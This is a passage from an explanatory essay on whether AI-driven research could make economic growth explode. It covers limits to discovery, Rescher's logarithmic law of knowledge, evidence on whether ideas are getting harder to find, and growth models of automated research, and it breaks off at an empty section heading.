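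Altman promises abundance but does not always expect GDP to reflect it. In March 2026, he suggested that GDP might plummet in a "forever deflationary world" (Fortune, 2026). Falling prices alone do not lower inflation-adjusted GDP. But if AI made many services almost free, statisticians might miss much of the benefit, and people could become much better off without explosive growth in measured GDP.

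Altman and Pachocki list accelerating the economy among OpenAI's three main goals, but they call a fully automated world unfulfilling and dangerous, and want people to keep deciding what is worth doing. If those decisions take time, they could also limit growth.

Forecasts of economic growth with AI vary widely. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, reports that the investment manager ARK Invest considers growth of 7 percent a year plausible, while the research group Epoch AI suggests that it could exceed 20 percent once certain preconditions are met. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.1 percentage points to annual growth over the next few years. Acemoglu and Epoch AI could both be right, because the preconditions might not be met in those years.

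### Energy, chips and robots

Altman thinks intelligence and energy have long been the main limits on human progress, and that both will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He imagines people building the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots would then mine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, which would build more chip factories and data centres. If this worked, labour would become something we could accumulate, like capital, and the economy could escape the diminishing returns that Solow described.

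Robots would still need materials and power. Anthropic says that chip production or electricity grid expansion might limit AI progress more than intelligence does, though it thinks a stall is unlikely. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) notes that Moore's Law, the steady improvement of computer chips, eventually ran into the difficulty of getting rid of heat. Herrmann-Pillath argues that thermodynamics limits AI-powered growth more generally.

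If Altman's forecast is right, energy will become more important as AI gets cheaper. He expects that once robots build the data centres, the cost of intelligence will fall to nearly the cost of the electricity it uses. The number of artificial researchers the world could afford would then depend mainly on how much electricity it could generate, and at what price.

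## Whether discovery itself has limits

Research by AI can raise growth for long only if there is enough left to discover. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent and the science journalist John Horgan think that important discoveries are finite and that scientists have already made most of the biggest ones. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thinks discoveries will never run out but will keep getting more expensive. The physicist David Deutsch agrees that they will never run out, and argues that people can solve any problem unless the laws of physics forbid a solution.

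### The case that science is nearly finished

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), Stent pointed out that some sciences have a limited subject. Once geographers have mapped every coastline, they have none left to find. Stent thought chemistry and biology would likewise be essentially complete once scientists understood the basic principles, even if many details remained. He thought physics might have no such end, but its questions would move ever further from anything people could observe or understand.

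Horgan made a similar case in *The End of Science* (1996). He restates it in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?*, where he limits it to "pure" science, the attempt to understand nature rather than to manipulate it. Many physicists now work on strings and multiverses, which are too small or too large to observe. Nobel Prize winners are also getting older, especially in physics. Biologists Horgan met at a workshop on the subject disagreed, because they thought CRISPR and other new tools were speeding up discovery.

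In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson suggested that physicists had probably established most of the grand principles of their subject. Radioactivity, quantum theory and special relativity all followed within 11 years. His mistake doesn't prove that all such predictions will fail, but it does show that experts can misjudge how much is left to discover in their own field.

Even if Horgan is right, growth could continue for a long time, because it depends mostly on applied knowledge. Chemists have known the basic laws that govern molecules for about a century. But there are about 10^60 drug-like molecules (Oettl 2026, *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*), and nobody can work out from those laws alone which of them would cure a disease. The end of pure science would probably hurt growth later, because without new science inventors might eventually get stuck, as Mokyr found they often did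 before 1700.

Horgan also blames the human brain, which evolved to help people reproduce, not to understand quantum field theory. AI might not have this limitation, but it would not make strings easier to observe.

### Deutsch's argument that problems are soluble

Deutsch argues the opposite in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Suppose that people could never cure a certain disease, no matter how much they learned. Something about nature would have to be stopping them every time, and that regularity would itself be a law of physics. So if no law of physics forbids a cure, people can cure the disease once they have the right knowledge.

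Deutsch's argument is a good reply to the claim that some problems are beyond us, but it doesn't show how much time or how many resources a solution will take. A cure that required a billion years of trial and error would still count as achievable. Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible, Rescher could still be right about the time and resources required, which matter more to a forecast of growth in the next few decades.

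### Why each discovery might cost more than the last

Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compares research to exploration. Scientists explore a range of physical conditions, such as temperature, pressure and particle speed. They begin with the conditions around them, which human senses evolved to deal with, and eventually learn all they can from unaided observation. To find anything new, they then need instruments to observe or create more extreme conditions.

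Instruments improve in generations, each roughly ten times as powerful as the one before. Once scientists have made the major discoveries that one generation allows, they can learn little more from it, however clever they are. Rescher calls this *discovery saturation*. They then need the next generation, which costs more because it has to reach more extreme conditions. The cost rises fastest near natural barriers such as absolute zero and the speed of light, where each step closer is much harder than the last.

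Rescher borrows an image from the astronomer Arthur Eddington. A fisherman whose net has a two-inch mesh will never catch smaller fish. He needs a finer net to learn about them, however carefully he studies his catch.

Rescher gives two reasons to think that discoveries will never run out. The first is that interesting phenomena are not clustered around the conditions people are used to, so there should be more to find beyond them. The second is that answers lead to new questions. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher* explains, each answer supplies an assumption that at least one further question depends on. For example, physicists could not ask what holds the atomic nucleus together until they knew it existed.

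Neither reason guarantees that later discoveries will be as useful as earlier ones. New questions could keep arising forever but become more and more trivial. People also live at ordinary temperatures and pressures, and most of what they buy has to work there, so discoveries about extreme conditions may be less useful. Extreme conditions can still have practical uses, though, as in most hospital MRI scanners, whose magnets work at about four degrees above absolute zero.

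In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher concludes that science has no theoretical limit and that people are limited only by what they can afford. This view is much more favorable to the explosive growth argument than Stent's, because an economy that grows tenfold can afford much better instruments, which would not help if there were nothing left to discover.

### Knowledge as the logarithm of information

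Rescher also tried to put a number on the rising cost. In *Epistemetrics*, he distinguishes information, which he measures roughly by the amount of text needed to state it, from knowledge, which is information that people have checked and organised into a coherent system. His law is that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information:

K = log I.

If knowledge is measured as the base-10 logarithm of the number of books, a library of 1,000 books contains 3 units of knowledge and a library of 10,000 contains 4. Gaining that one unit takes 9,000 more books, and gaining the next takes another 90,000. Doubling knowledge from 3 units to 6 takes a million books in total. So if the amount of information grows by a fixed percentage each year, knowledge grows by a fixed amount each year.

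In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt explains how Rescher arrived at this law. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, and he inferred that the returns must be logarithmic. The inference could be wrong, because discoveries would also come steadily if research had to be done in sequence.

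Cotton-Barratt reached the same law by considering a field with many unrelated problems of very different difficulty. Suppose a field has 20 problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve, 20 that cost between $10 million and $100 million, and so on. If researchers start with the cheapest, each tenfold increase in spending solves about 20 more. This explanation does not rely on instruments, as Rescher's does, and Cotton-Barratt thinks Rescher's applies only to some fields.

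Rescher expects his law to break down at both ends of a field's life, with higher returns at the start and possibly lower returns near the end. For a long time, then, a field that is slowly running out of problems could look just like one that never will. Even if the law fits the past well, that does not show that Rescher is right and Stent is wrong.

### Testing the law

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the size of the research workforce. The law held except when the disciplines were young. The number of first-rate contributors then grew more like the square root of the total number of researchers, so a hundred times as many researchers would include ten times as many first-rate ones. As Rescher predicted,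 returns grew more slowly the higher the standard of quality. They also fluctuated a great deal, which suggests that science advances in cycles.

Mathematics and physics followed the same pattern. Rescher's explanation is difficult to apply to mathematics, because nineteenth-century mathematicians did not need better and better instruments. Cotton-Barratt's explanation fits more easily, since mathematicians also tend to solve the easier problems first.

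The result depends on what one counts. When Wagner-Döbler counted new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of people, returns were constant or increasing. Cotton-Barratt also doubts that the number of first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, analyzed 213 million publications from 1800 to 2020 and 7.6 million patents. They measured knowledge by how much structure the citations between papers create. The number of papers grew exponentially, but this measure grew almost linearly, with changes of slope around major breakthroughs.

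The measure may explain much of this result. It is the difference between two entropies, which are measures of uncertainty, and the entropy of a network of n papers cannot exceed log n. If the number of papers grows exponentially, the measure cannot keep growing faster than linearly, whatever scientists discover. In one test that avoids this problem, Kang and colleagues looked at 61 mathematical conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in how long they had taken to prove. But mathematicians could take just as long over each conjecture and still prove more every year.

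All of these tests depend on measuring importance, which is difficult. Rescher imagines an ideal textbook of a subject and measures each idea's importance by how much space the book would give it, or how often the book would cite it. A review of *Epistemetrics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the tool people use most is not always the most important. A rarely used tool may be the only one that can do its job. Real citations also reflect fashion and politics, and authors often cite work in order to attack it. The ideal textbook avoids these distortions, but somebody would have to decide what is important before writing it, and no data could prove that judgment wrong.

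The reviewer also doubts that knowledge always becomes more complex as it grows, because a new concept can remove old complications. Condorcet had argued that general laws and better notation can do the same.

### What the law would mean for growth

Rescher's law is about knowledge, while growth theory is about productivity. To connect them, assume that each unit of knowledge raises productivity (A) by the same percentage. With natural logarithms, K = log I then gives

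A = e^(cK) = I^c,

where c measures how useful knowledge is. Now let I be cumulative research, meaning all the research effort that people have ever made. It increases each year by that year's effort, R, so its growth rate is R/I. The growth rate of A is c times as large, and because I = A^(1/c),

growth rate of A = c·R/I = c·R·A^(−1/c).

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 1/c, so a philosopher's law about libraries leads to the semi-endogenous growth model that Jones uses.

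With β at 3.1, the value used earlier for the US economy, c is about 0.32, so ten times as much cumulative research makes the economy about 2.1 times as productive. Growing at 30 percent a year for 20 years would make the economy about 190 times as large. If productivity alone had to provide that growth, cumulative research would have to reach about 12 million times its starting level. Extra machines and robots would provide some of the growth, so the research needed could be much smaller.

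Under this law, progress gets much harder as productivity rises, but an explosion is not ruled out. Each time productivity doubles, a further 1 percent increase takes 2^3.1, or about 8.6, times as much research effort. Growth speeds up if research effort rises by more than that factor with each doubling. The human population cannot grow nearly that fast in response to higher productivity, but the number of AI researchers might, if companies could build chips and power stations quickly enough.

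This argument depends heavily on the assumption that each unit of knowledge raises productivity by a fixed percentage. If each unit added a fixed amount instead, percentage growth would fade towards zero even if research effort grew exponentially for ever. Cotton-Barratt gives some support for the fixed-percentage assumption. Two independent improvements that each halve the cost of a product would together cut it to a quarter. Logarithmic returns would then explain why, in many industries, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time production doubles.

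### Combining old ideas into new ones

Rescher compares research to travelling ever further from home. Other writers think that most new ideas are combinations of old ones, in which case the number of possible discoveries grows with every success. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled this process, known as *recombinant growth*. In his example, Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament that worked in his light bulb. Other inventors could then combine the bulb with other things to make headlights and desk lamps.

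*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an article about Weitzman's model, works through an example. A society with 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of them are useful, it gains 49 new ideas. Its 149 ideas then form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more ideas. Growth is modest for several rounds and then explodes, with the number of untested pairs rising from 1.6 million in one round to 153 million in the next.

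Testing pairs of ideas costs money. At $1 million per pair, the entire US output of 2020 would pay for 21 million tests. Once there are more pairs than anyone can afford to test, the number of possible ideas hardly matters. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, therefore argues that the ultimate limit is people's capacity to process potential ideas, not the supply of them. Growth can stop if good combinations become much more expensive to find, and it can become hyperbolic if they become less expensive to find, for example because of AI. In between, it stays exponential.

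Having more combinations to try does not guarantee that the best ones keep getting better. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones treats each combination as a recipe with a randomly drawn productivity. Suppose the draws follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the best recipe so far is at the mean, researchers need to try two new ones on average to beat it. If it is one standard deviation above the mean, they need about six, and if it is five above, they need more than 3 million. Jones finds that the number of recipes can grow fast enough to offset this, so that productivity still grows exponentially. But his model assumes that researchers can evaluate every recipe without using time or resources. If each trial used some, progress would be slower.

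The outcome is different if exceptional ideas are more common than a bell curve implies. In an earlier model by the economist Samuel Kortum, idea quality follows a Pareto distribution, as large fortunes do. A fixed share of the ideas that beat the best one so far are then at least twice as good, however good that one is. As a result, the quality of the best of I ideas grows in proportion to I^c, as in the formula derived from Rescher's law. The formula therefore holds only if very good ideas stay fairly common, which nobody can check for ideas that don't exist yet.

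### AI as a search tool

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, add AI to this picture. A researcher who knows n ideas can combine any number of them at once, which gives 2^n possible combinations. With 266 ideas there are already about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The number of discoveries depends on how well researchers can search this space, which the model describes with a parameter, θ:

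discoveries = (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where Z = 2^n.

As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches log Z, so discoveries rise only in proportion to n. A researcher who knows 100 ideas then makes five times as many discoveries as one who knows 20. If θ is 0.1, the first researcher makes about 340 times as many. If θ stays above zero forever, even by a tiny amount, growth eventually accelerates without limit.

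Agrawal and colleagues assume that the space of combinations eventually becomes too complicated for any search technology, and θ falls back to zero. A better AI then raises growth for a while but leaves the long-run rate unchanged. They do not derive this limit, although the number of possible combinations makes it plausible. An AI would not need to check every combination if it could recognise promising regions, but it would have to keep getting better at this as the space grew.

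In the model, AI that helps researchers find and use existing knowledge has a more lasting effect, because it raises the long-run growth rate as well as the short-run one. It eases what economists call the *burden of knowledge*, the problem that each person can master a smaller share of knowledge as the total stock grows.

### Which costs AI could lower

Measured research productivity has been falling, and how much AI could help depends on the cause. If the cause is the burden of knowledge, AI may be able to lift it, because that burden comes from the limits of human memory and attention. AI would help less if researchers have already found the easiest ideas, which economists call *fishing out*. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) make this distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* by comparing researchers to fishermen and ideas to fish in a pond. The comparison assumes a fixed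 supply of ideas, but if new ideas create further combinations, research also adds to the supply. The paper itself suggests that AI might eventually make ideas easier to find.

Rescher also considers the cost of scientific instruments, including equipment for processing data as well as collecting it. AI could make the processing much cheaper. It could also postpone discovery saturation by getting more out of data that scientists already have. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins by training on structures that laboratories had spent decades determining.

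Better processing can sometimes partly make up for a bad instrument. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes how scientists used existing algorithms to sharpen images blurred by a flaw in the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror. Doctors later used the same algorithms in medical screening, which is also an example of recombination. But no algorithm could recover everything that the mirror had blurred, and in 1993 astronauts installed corrective optics.

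AI may also draw researchers toward topics where data is already plentiful. Hao and colleagues, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, studied papers published between 1980 and 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6 percent. But after a new version of AlphaFold appeared, basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

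Competition could make the narrowing worse. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, and these combinations lead to bigger breakthroughs. But AI also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, so a risky breakthrough earns money for less time. As AI takes over more research tasks, companies may at first attempt more radical combinations and then shift to small improvements.

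Scientific instruments are harder to make cheaper. AI might design a better particle accelerator, and robots might help build it, but someone would still have to supply the materials and power. Similarly, AI can screen billions of molecules, but the best drug candidates still have to go through clinical trials. Oettl expects software to be different, since developers can do almost all their testing on a computer. AI researchers have the same advantage, but if they need ever larger computers to learn how the next generation of models behaves, they too will face the rising costs that Rescher describes.

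## Whether ideas are getting harder to find

Rescher's law is about science, but economic growth depends on how much research it takes to improve the things people use. The best-known attempt to measure this is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) conclude that research effort is "rising substantially while research productivity is declining sharply". A newer study of US firms contradicts this conclusion and suggests that the problem arises after the ideas have been found.

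### How much research progress takes

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as

research productivity = percentage progress per year / effective number of researchers.

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which is how many people the budget could hire if it all went to salaries. In Romer's model, this ratio stays constant.

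Research productivity for a whole economy can be misleading. If the number of products doubles and each still has ten researchers, every product improves as fast as before, but the total number of researchers has doubled. Research productivity then seems to have halved, even though ideas are no harder to find. Bloom and colleagues therefore look at individual products as well.

The paper's most famous case is Moore's Law. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, growing roughly 35 percent a year. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity halved about every ten years. The table gives results for several fields, as summarised in Bui's *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2025), a set of slides about the paper. Where a field has two numbers, the first covers research broadly and the second covers only work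 on seeds or clinical trials.

| Field | Measure of progress | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Transistor density | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 5- or 23-fold | down 12- or 52-fold |
| Soybeans, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 7- or 23-fold | down 6- or 19-fold |
| Cotton, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 1.7- or 11-fold | up 1.7-fold or down 4-fold |
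| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Yield per acre | up 2- or 6-fold | down 4- or 12-fold |
| Breast cancer | Years of life saved | up 6- or 16-fold | down 8- or 23-fold |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | up 5- or 24-fold | down 5- or 25-fold |
| 469 listed US firms, over three decades | Sales growth | up 4-fold | down 9-fold |

The decline is not universal, since on the broad measure cotton research became more productive, as did cancer research until the mid-1980s. The figures for firms are crude because a company's sales can grow for many reasons besides research. But Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline among US manufacturers, even when they counted scientists directly instead of dividing budgets by wages.

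Across the US economy, research effort has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity has fallen by about 5 percent a year, so the country would have to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth steady.

What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* describes similar findings elsewhere. Boeing and Hünermund found that research productivity had declined among firms in Germany and, more steeply, in China. Results for Japanese industries were mixed. In a 2020 master's thesis, Besiroglu found that the number of people working on computer vision, a branch of AI, had increased about tenfold without progress visibly speeding up. AI research may therefore be getting harder too, like the fields it is supposed to speed up.

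### Objections to the measurements

Researchers may have changed their goals. A crop that resists pests can make farming more profitable without raising yields much, and chip designers care about more than density. What's New Under the Sun accepts this point but doubts that it can explain declines this large. Corn research could be as productive as ever only if the share aimed at yields had fallen by 83 to 95 percent. For chips, the share aimed at density would need to have fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent.

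Bloom and colleagues reply more generally that research effort in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so if research productivity were constant, the true rate of progress would have to double just as often. Underestimating progress by the same amount every year could not hide such an acceleration.

The blog Nintil points out that the chip result depends heavily on Intel. When Bloom and colleagues count only Intel's research, productivity falls 347-fold, so perhaps one company got worse at research. Their other estimates range from a fivefold to a 26-fold fall, so the size of the decline is uncertain, though every estimate shows one.

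A different objection is that percentage growth is the wrong benchmark. In *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth questions why a fixed number of researchers should produce constant percentage growth. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of a cook who invents one recipe a year. The eleventh recipe adds 10 percent to the collection and the 101st only 1 percent, though the cook is as inventive as ever.

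In the idea production function, this cook has a β of 1. The objection works well for chips. Density rose about 3 million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each researcher now adds more than 100,000 times as many transistors per chip each year. The objection works less well for medicine, where Bloom and colleagues count years of life saved rather than percentages and still find a decline in research productivity. For the economy as a whole, they estimate a β of 3.1, which means even equal absolute gains have become harder to achieve.

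### Why β matters for where automation would pay

β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate of progress. For chips, this is 6.8 percent divided by 35 percent, or about 0.2. Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips have improved so much faster that each further 1 percent has become only slightly harder. This helps explain why companies keep pouring money into a field whose research productivity is collapsing.

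If a field permanently doubles its research effort, its technology eventually becomes 2^(1/β) times as good as it would otherwise have been. That is a gain of about 25 percent for the whole economy, where β is 3.1, and a factor of 32 for chips. Corn's β is between 4 and 7 if its yields rise by 1.5 percent a year, the average for the four crops, so doubling the research would eventually raise yields by only 10 to 19 percent. Automated researchers would therefore achieve far more in chip design than in corn breeding, as long as they could do both jobs equally well.

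This comparison depends on how one measures progress, because the measure affects β. If each 1 percent increase in chip density makes computers only 0.1 percent more valuable, progress measured by value is a tenth as fast, and β is 2 instead of 0.2. Doubling chip research would then eventually multiply density by 32 but make computers only about 41 percent more valuable. The low β for chips shows that engineers can keep increasing density, but it is little evidence of how much the rest of the economy gains. The same caution applies to using β to judge whether automated research could speed itself up.

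### The burden of knowledge

One reason for falling research productivity may be the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that newcomers must learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the growth theorist Charles Jones) studied it in a 2009 paper. Newcomers can train for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly and rely on colleagues for the knowledge they lack.

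Jones found signs of both responses in data on US inventors. Over time, inventors first patented at older ages, specialised more, and worked in larger teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge also specialised more and worked in larger teams. The age at first invention differed little between fields, which suggests that people in fields with more to learn specialise more instead of studying for longer.

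These trends fit the theory well, but larger teams could also result from cheaper communication or more expensive equipment. The trends also don't show how much the burden slows growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Jones uses a model, rather than data on output, to connect inventors' ages and team sizes to economic growth.

An AI system trained on the whole scientific literature would seem to escape much of this burden. Every copy of the system starts with the same knowledge, whereas every human chemist has to learn chemistry from the beginning. A single model can also cover both chemistry and law, so it may need fewer collaborators from other fields.

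AI is unlikely to escape this problem completely. Much of what a good experimenter knows never appears in print, and neither do most failed experiments. A model may also have read about a technique without being able to use it well. And if all its copies have learned the same things in the same way, they may pursue the same ideas and waste some of the time saved on education.

How much this would help growth depends on how much of β the burden explains. Suppose that removing it lowered β from 3.1 to 2. Research effort growing at 4 percent a year would then raise productivity by 2 percent a year instead of 1.3. That would be a big improvement, but growth would still be far from explosive unless AI also made research effort grow much faster.

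### What happens when the population shrinks

Charles Jones has also shown that in semi-endogenous growth models, if the population shrinks, growth slows and eventually ends, so living standards level off while the population dwindles.

If research effort shrinks at a rate n and productivity currently grows at a rate g, the idea production function gives a ceiling:

highest possible A / today's A = (1 + βg/(λn))^(1/β).

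If β is 3.1, λ is 1 and g is 1.3 percent, a research workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year can raise productivity by only about 68 percent, however long it continues. If it shrinks by half a percent a year, productivity roughly doubles before it levels off. Growth would end even in Romer's model, where β is zero, but with a workforce shrinking by 1 percent a year, productivity would first rise to about 3.7 times its present level.

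A country can delay this outcome by moving more people into research, but not indefinitely. AI could remove the limit, because the number of artificial researchers would not depend on the number of births. Fertility is below replacement in much of the world, so AI could matter a great deal for growth even if it only kept the growth rate from falling.

### The evidence from firms

Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of finding ideas from growth in yields, sales or productivity, but this growth also depends on how quickly people adopt new ideas. If seed companies were developing better varieties as easily as ever but farmers were slow to plant them, yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this example to argue that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

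Fort and colleagues examine the two steps separately, using patents to measure ideas. They match about 90 percent of US patents to Census Bureau records on private employers outside agriculture from 1977 to 2021. Because many patents are trivial, they also count how often other firms cite each patent and identify breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones.

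On the first step, from research to ideas, they find little sign of decline:

- Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose by about half. Among firms listed on the stock market they fell, which may be why earlier studies found a decline. Manufacturers, on which much of that work focused, went from more than 70 percent of patents in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.
- When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent in the late 1970s, it went on to obtain about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, it obtained about 4.6 percent more.
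- After accounting for research effort, patenting common to all firms clearly declined in only two of 18 versions of the analysis. One of the two, however, compares patents granted with research spending, which is perhaps the most direct test.

The second step, from ideas to growth, did not weaken within firms either. Between 1977 and 1982, firms whose patent stock grew by an extra 10 percentage points saw sales per worker grow by an extra 1.2 points. Between 2012 and 2017, the figure was 3.7 points.

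The growth that firms had in common, regardless of their patents, did decline. It rose until the early 1990s and then fell back to roughly its late-1970s level. So the problem that Fort and colleagues identify is in how ideas lead to growth, but not in individual firms' ability to profit from their own ideas.

They suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's discoveries. Asterisk cites two studies that fit this explanation. Decker and colleagues found that individual firms' productivity had grown as fast as before, but that less productive firms had gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attributed most of the decline in business dynamism to weaker firms no longer catching up with the leaders. Goldschlag and Ozimek (Goldschlag is also an author of the firm study) also point to slower workforce growth, which reduces the number of new companies, and to lobbying by large firms.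 Nobody has yet shown how much each factor contributes.

### How far the two studies disagree

The two papers' results conflict much less than their titles do. Bloom and colleagues ask how much research it takes to raise technology by a given percentage, while Fort and colleagues mostly ask how much it takes to get another patent. A steady number of patents per dollar is like the cook's one new recipe a year, and corresponds to a β of about 1. In Romer's model, the same amount of research produces more and more ideas, because researchers have ever more knowledge to build on.

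Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more patents do not guarantee a higher growth rate of patents, but they report that the total stock of patents has grown faster over time. Research spending almost tripled, however, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues define it would have stayed constant only if the growth rate of the stock had almost tripled too.

The link to sales is also measured in percentages. A firm with 100 patents needs 10 more to increase its total by 10 percent, while a firm with 1,000 needs 100 more. Each additional patent can therefore contribute less to growth even while the measured link stays strong. If β is 1 for patents, and a 1 percent increase in patents raises productivity by 0.37 percent, as in the latest period, then β for productivity is 1/0.37, or about 2.7. This rough calculation ignores what other firms gain from each patent, but the result is surprisingly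 close to 3.1.

Patents are also an imperfect measure of ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and the best inventions may have become harder to find without affecting the number of patents. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less meaningful, their link to growth should have weakened. But a patent can also help a firm take customers from its rivals, which adds little to the economy as a whole. Some evidence suggests this has become more common. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) finds that the returns to research in US manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018, but that firms' research also became obsolete sooner as technological rivalry increased.

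The timing supports Bloom and colleagues' view that ideas are getting harder to find. Research effort has been growing faster than its results since the 1930s, while the decline in common growth that Fort and colleagues find began in the 1990s. Weaker competition or slower diffusion could explain part of the recent slowdown, but not the preceding 60 years. Markets don't convincingly explain the fall in research productivity for chips either, since manufacturers kept adopting denser designs on schedule and still needed 18 times as many researchers to develop them.

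### What each explanation implies for AI

If ideas are getting harder to find, a vast supply of artificial researchers is what the economy needs. Goldschlag and Ozimek say the answer would be a "country of more and more geniuses". Each researcher would contribute less and less, but AI companies could compensate by running more copies, as long as they had enough chips and electricity.

If the main obstacle comes after the research is done, adding researchers of any kind helps less. In Fort and colleagues' analysis, firms' own patents account for 19 of the 70 percentage points by which patenting firms' sales grew over four decades, or about half a point a year. Doubling the growth of every firm's patent stock would add roughly another half point a year. This estimate leaves out the benefits to other firms, which are central to Romer's theory and could be much larger, but Fort and colleagues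 suspect that those benefits have declined.

AI might also help ideas spread. If weaker firms fall behind because they don't know how to use the best methods, an AI adviser could teach them. It would help less if leading firms keep competitors out through patents, acquisitions or political connections. The leading firms could also use AI themselves.

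## When automated research would make growth explode

Even if ideas keep getting harder to find, growth can accelerate as long as research effort rises faster than the difficulty. Research effort apparently did rise that fast for most of history, because better technology let the world support more people, and more people had more ideas.

### The loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993. Ord (2026) reports in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Kremer looked back about a million years and found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. According to the rough figures in Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), the world's population took 1,760 years to double twice, from 200 million in the year 0 to 800 million.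 The next three doublings took 140, 60 and 40 years, with the last ending in 2000.

The idea production function shows why. Suppose the number of people with new ideas (R) rises in proportion to technology (A), because better farming feeds more of them. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = δ·A^λ·A^(−β) = δ·A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as technology improves. In the simplest case, λ is 1 and β is 0, and the growth rate is proportional to the level of technology, A.

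The loop broke when rising incomes no longer led people in richer societies to have more children. World population growth peaked in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Once better technology no longer leads to more people, A^λ drops out of the equation, leaving only A^(−β). Growth then slows unless research effort rises for some other reason, such as longer schooling.

### How AI could restore the loop

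Artificial researchers run on computer chips, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for computing power, so that research effort is C times A. If C stays fixed, the growth rate of A is again proportional to A^(λ−β), and growth explodes only if λ exceeds β.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and software efficiency takes a year to double the first time. The second doubling takes eight and a half months and the third takes six. In the equation, efficiency reaches infinity after about 3.4 years. If β is 1.5 instead, the second doubling takes 17 months and the third takes two years, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

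Economists often express the same condition as a ratio, the *returns to research*, r = λ/β. This is the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. For the US economy as a whole, with β at 3.1 and λ at 1, r is only about 0.32. The case for an explosion therefore depends on fields such as software and chips, where the difficulty of finding new ideas seems to rise much more slowly.

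The mathematician I. J. Good overlooked this condition in 1965. He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But progress could level off even if every machine designed a better successor. If the first successor is 10 percent better, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21 percent better than the original. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds that a shortage of computing power or data could also stop the process.

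In their 2017 paper, Aghion, Jones and Jones study how automating research would affect the whole economy. They distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, as when machines do all the work of production while technology keeps improving. In the other, called a singularity, output reaches infinity at a finite date. Automating research can cause a singularity, even if machines do only part of the research.

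Suppose machines perform a share f of research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one. If λ is 1 and 1 − α is the share of income that goes to labour, the condition for a singularity is

f/((1−α)β) > 1.

One percent more machines raises research effort by f percent, which eventually raises productivity by f/β percent. Higher productivity makes more machines worth buying. If labour's share is two thirds, each 1 percent rise in productivity eventually raises both output and the number of machines by 1.5 percent. Growth explodes if the original 1 percent increase in machines leads to a further increase of more than 1 percent.

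With β at 3.1, even complete automation of research (f = 1) gives only 0.48. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, so that every task is essential, partial automation cannot sustain an explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives this as the reason Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasise full automation.

### Adding up several loops

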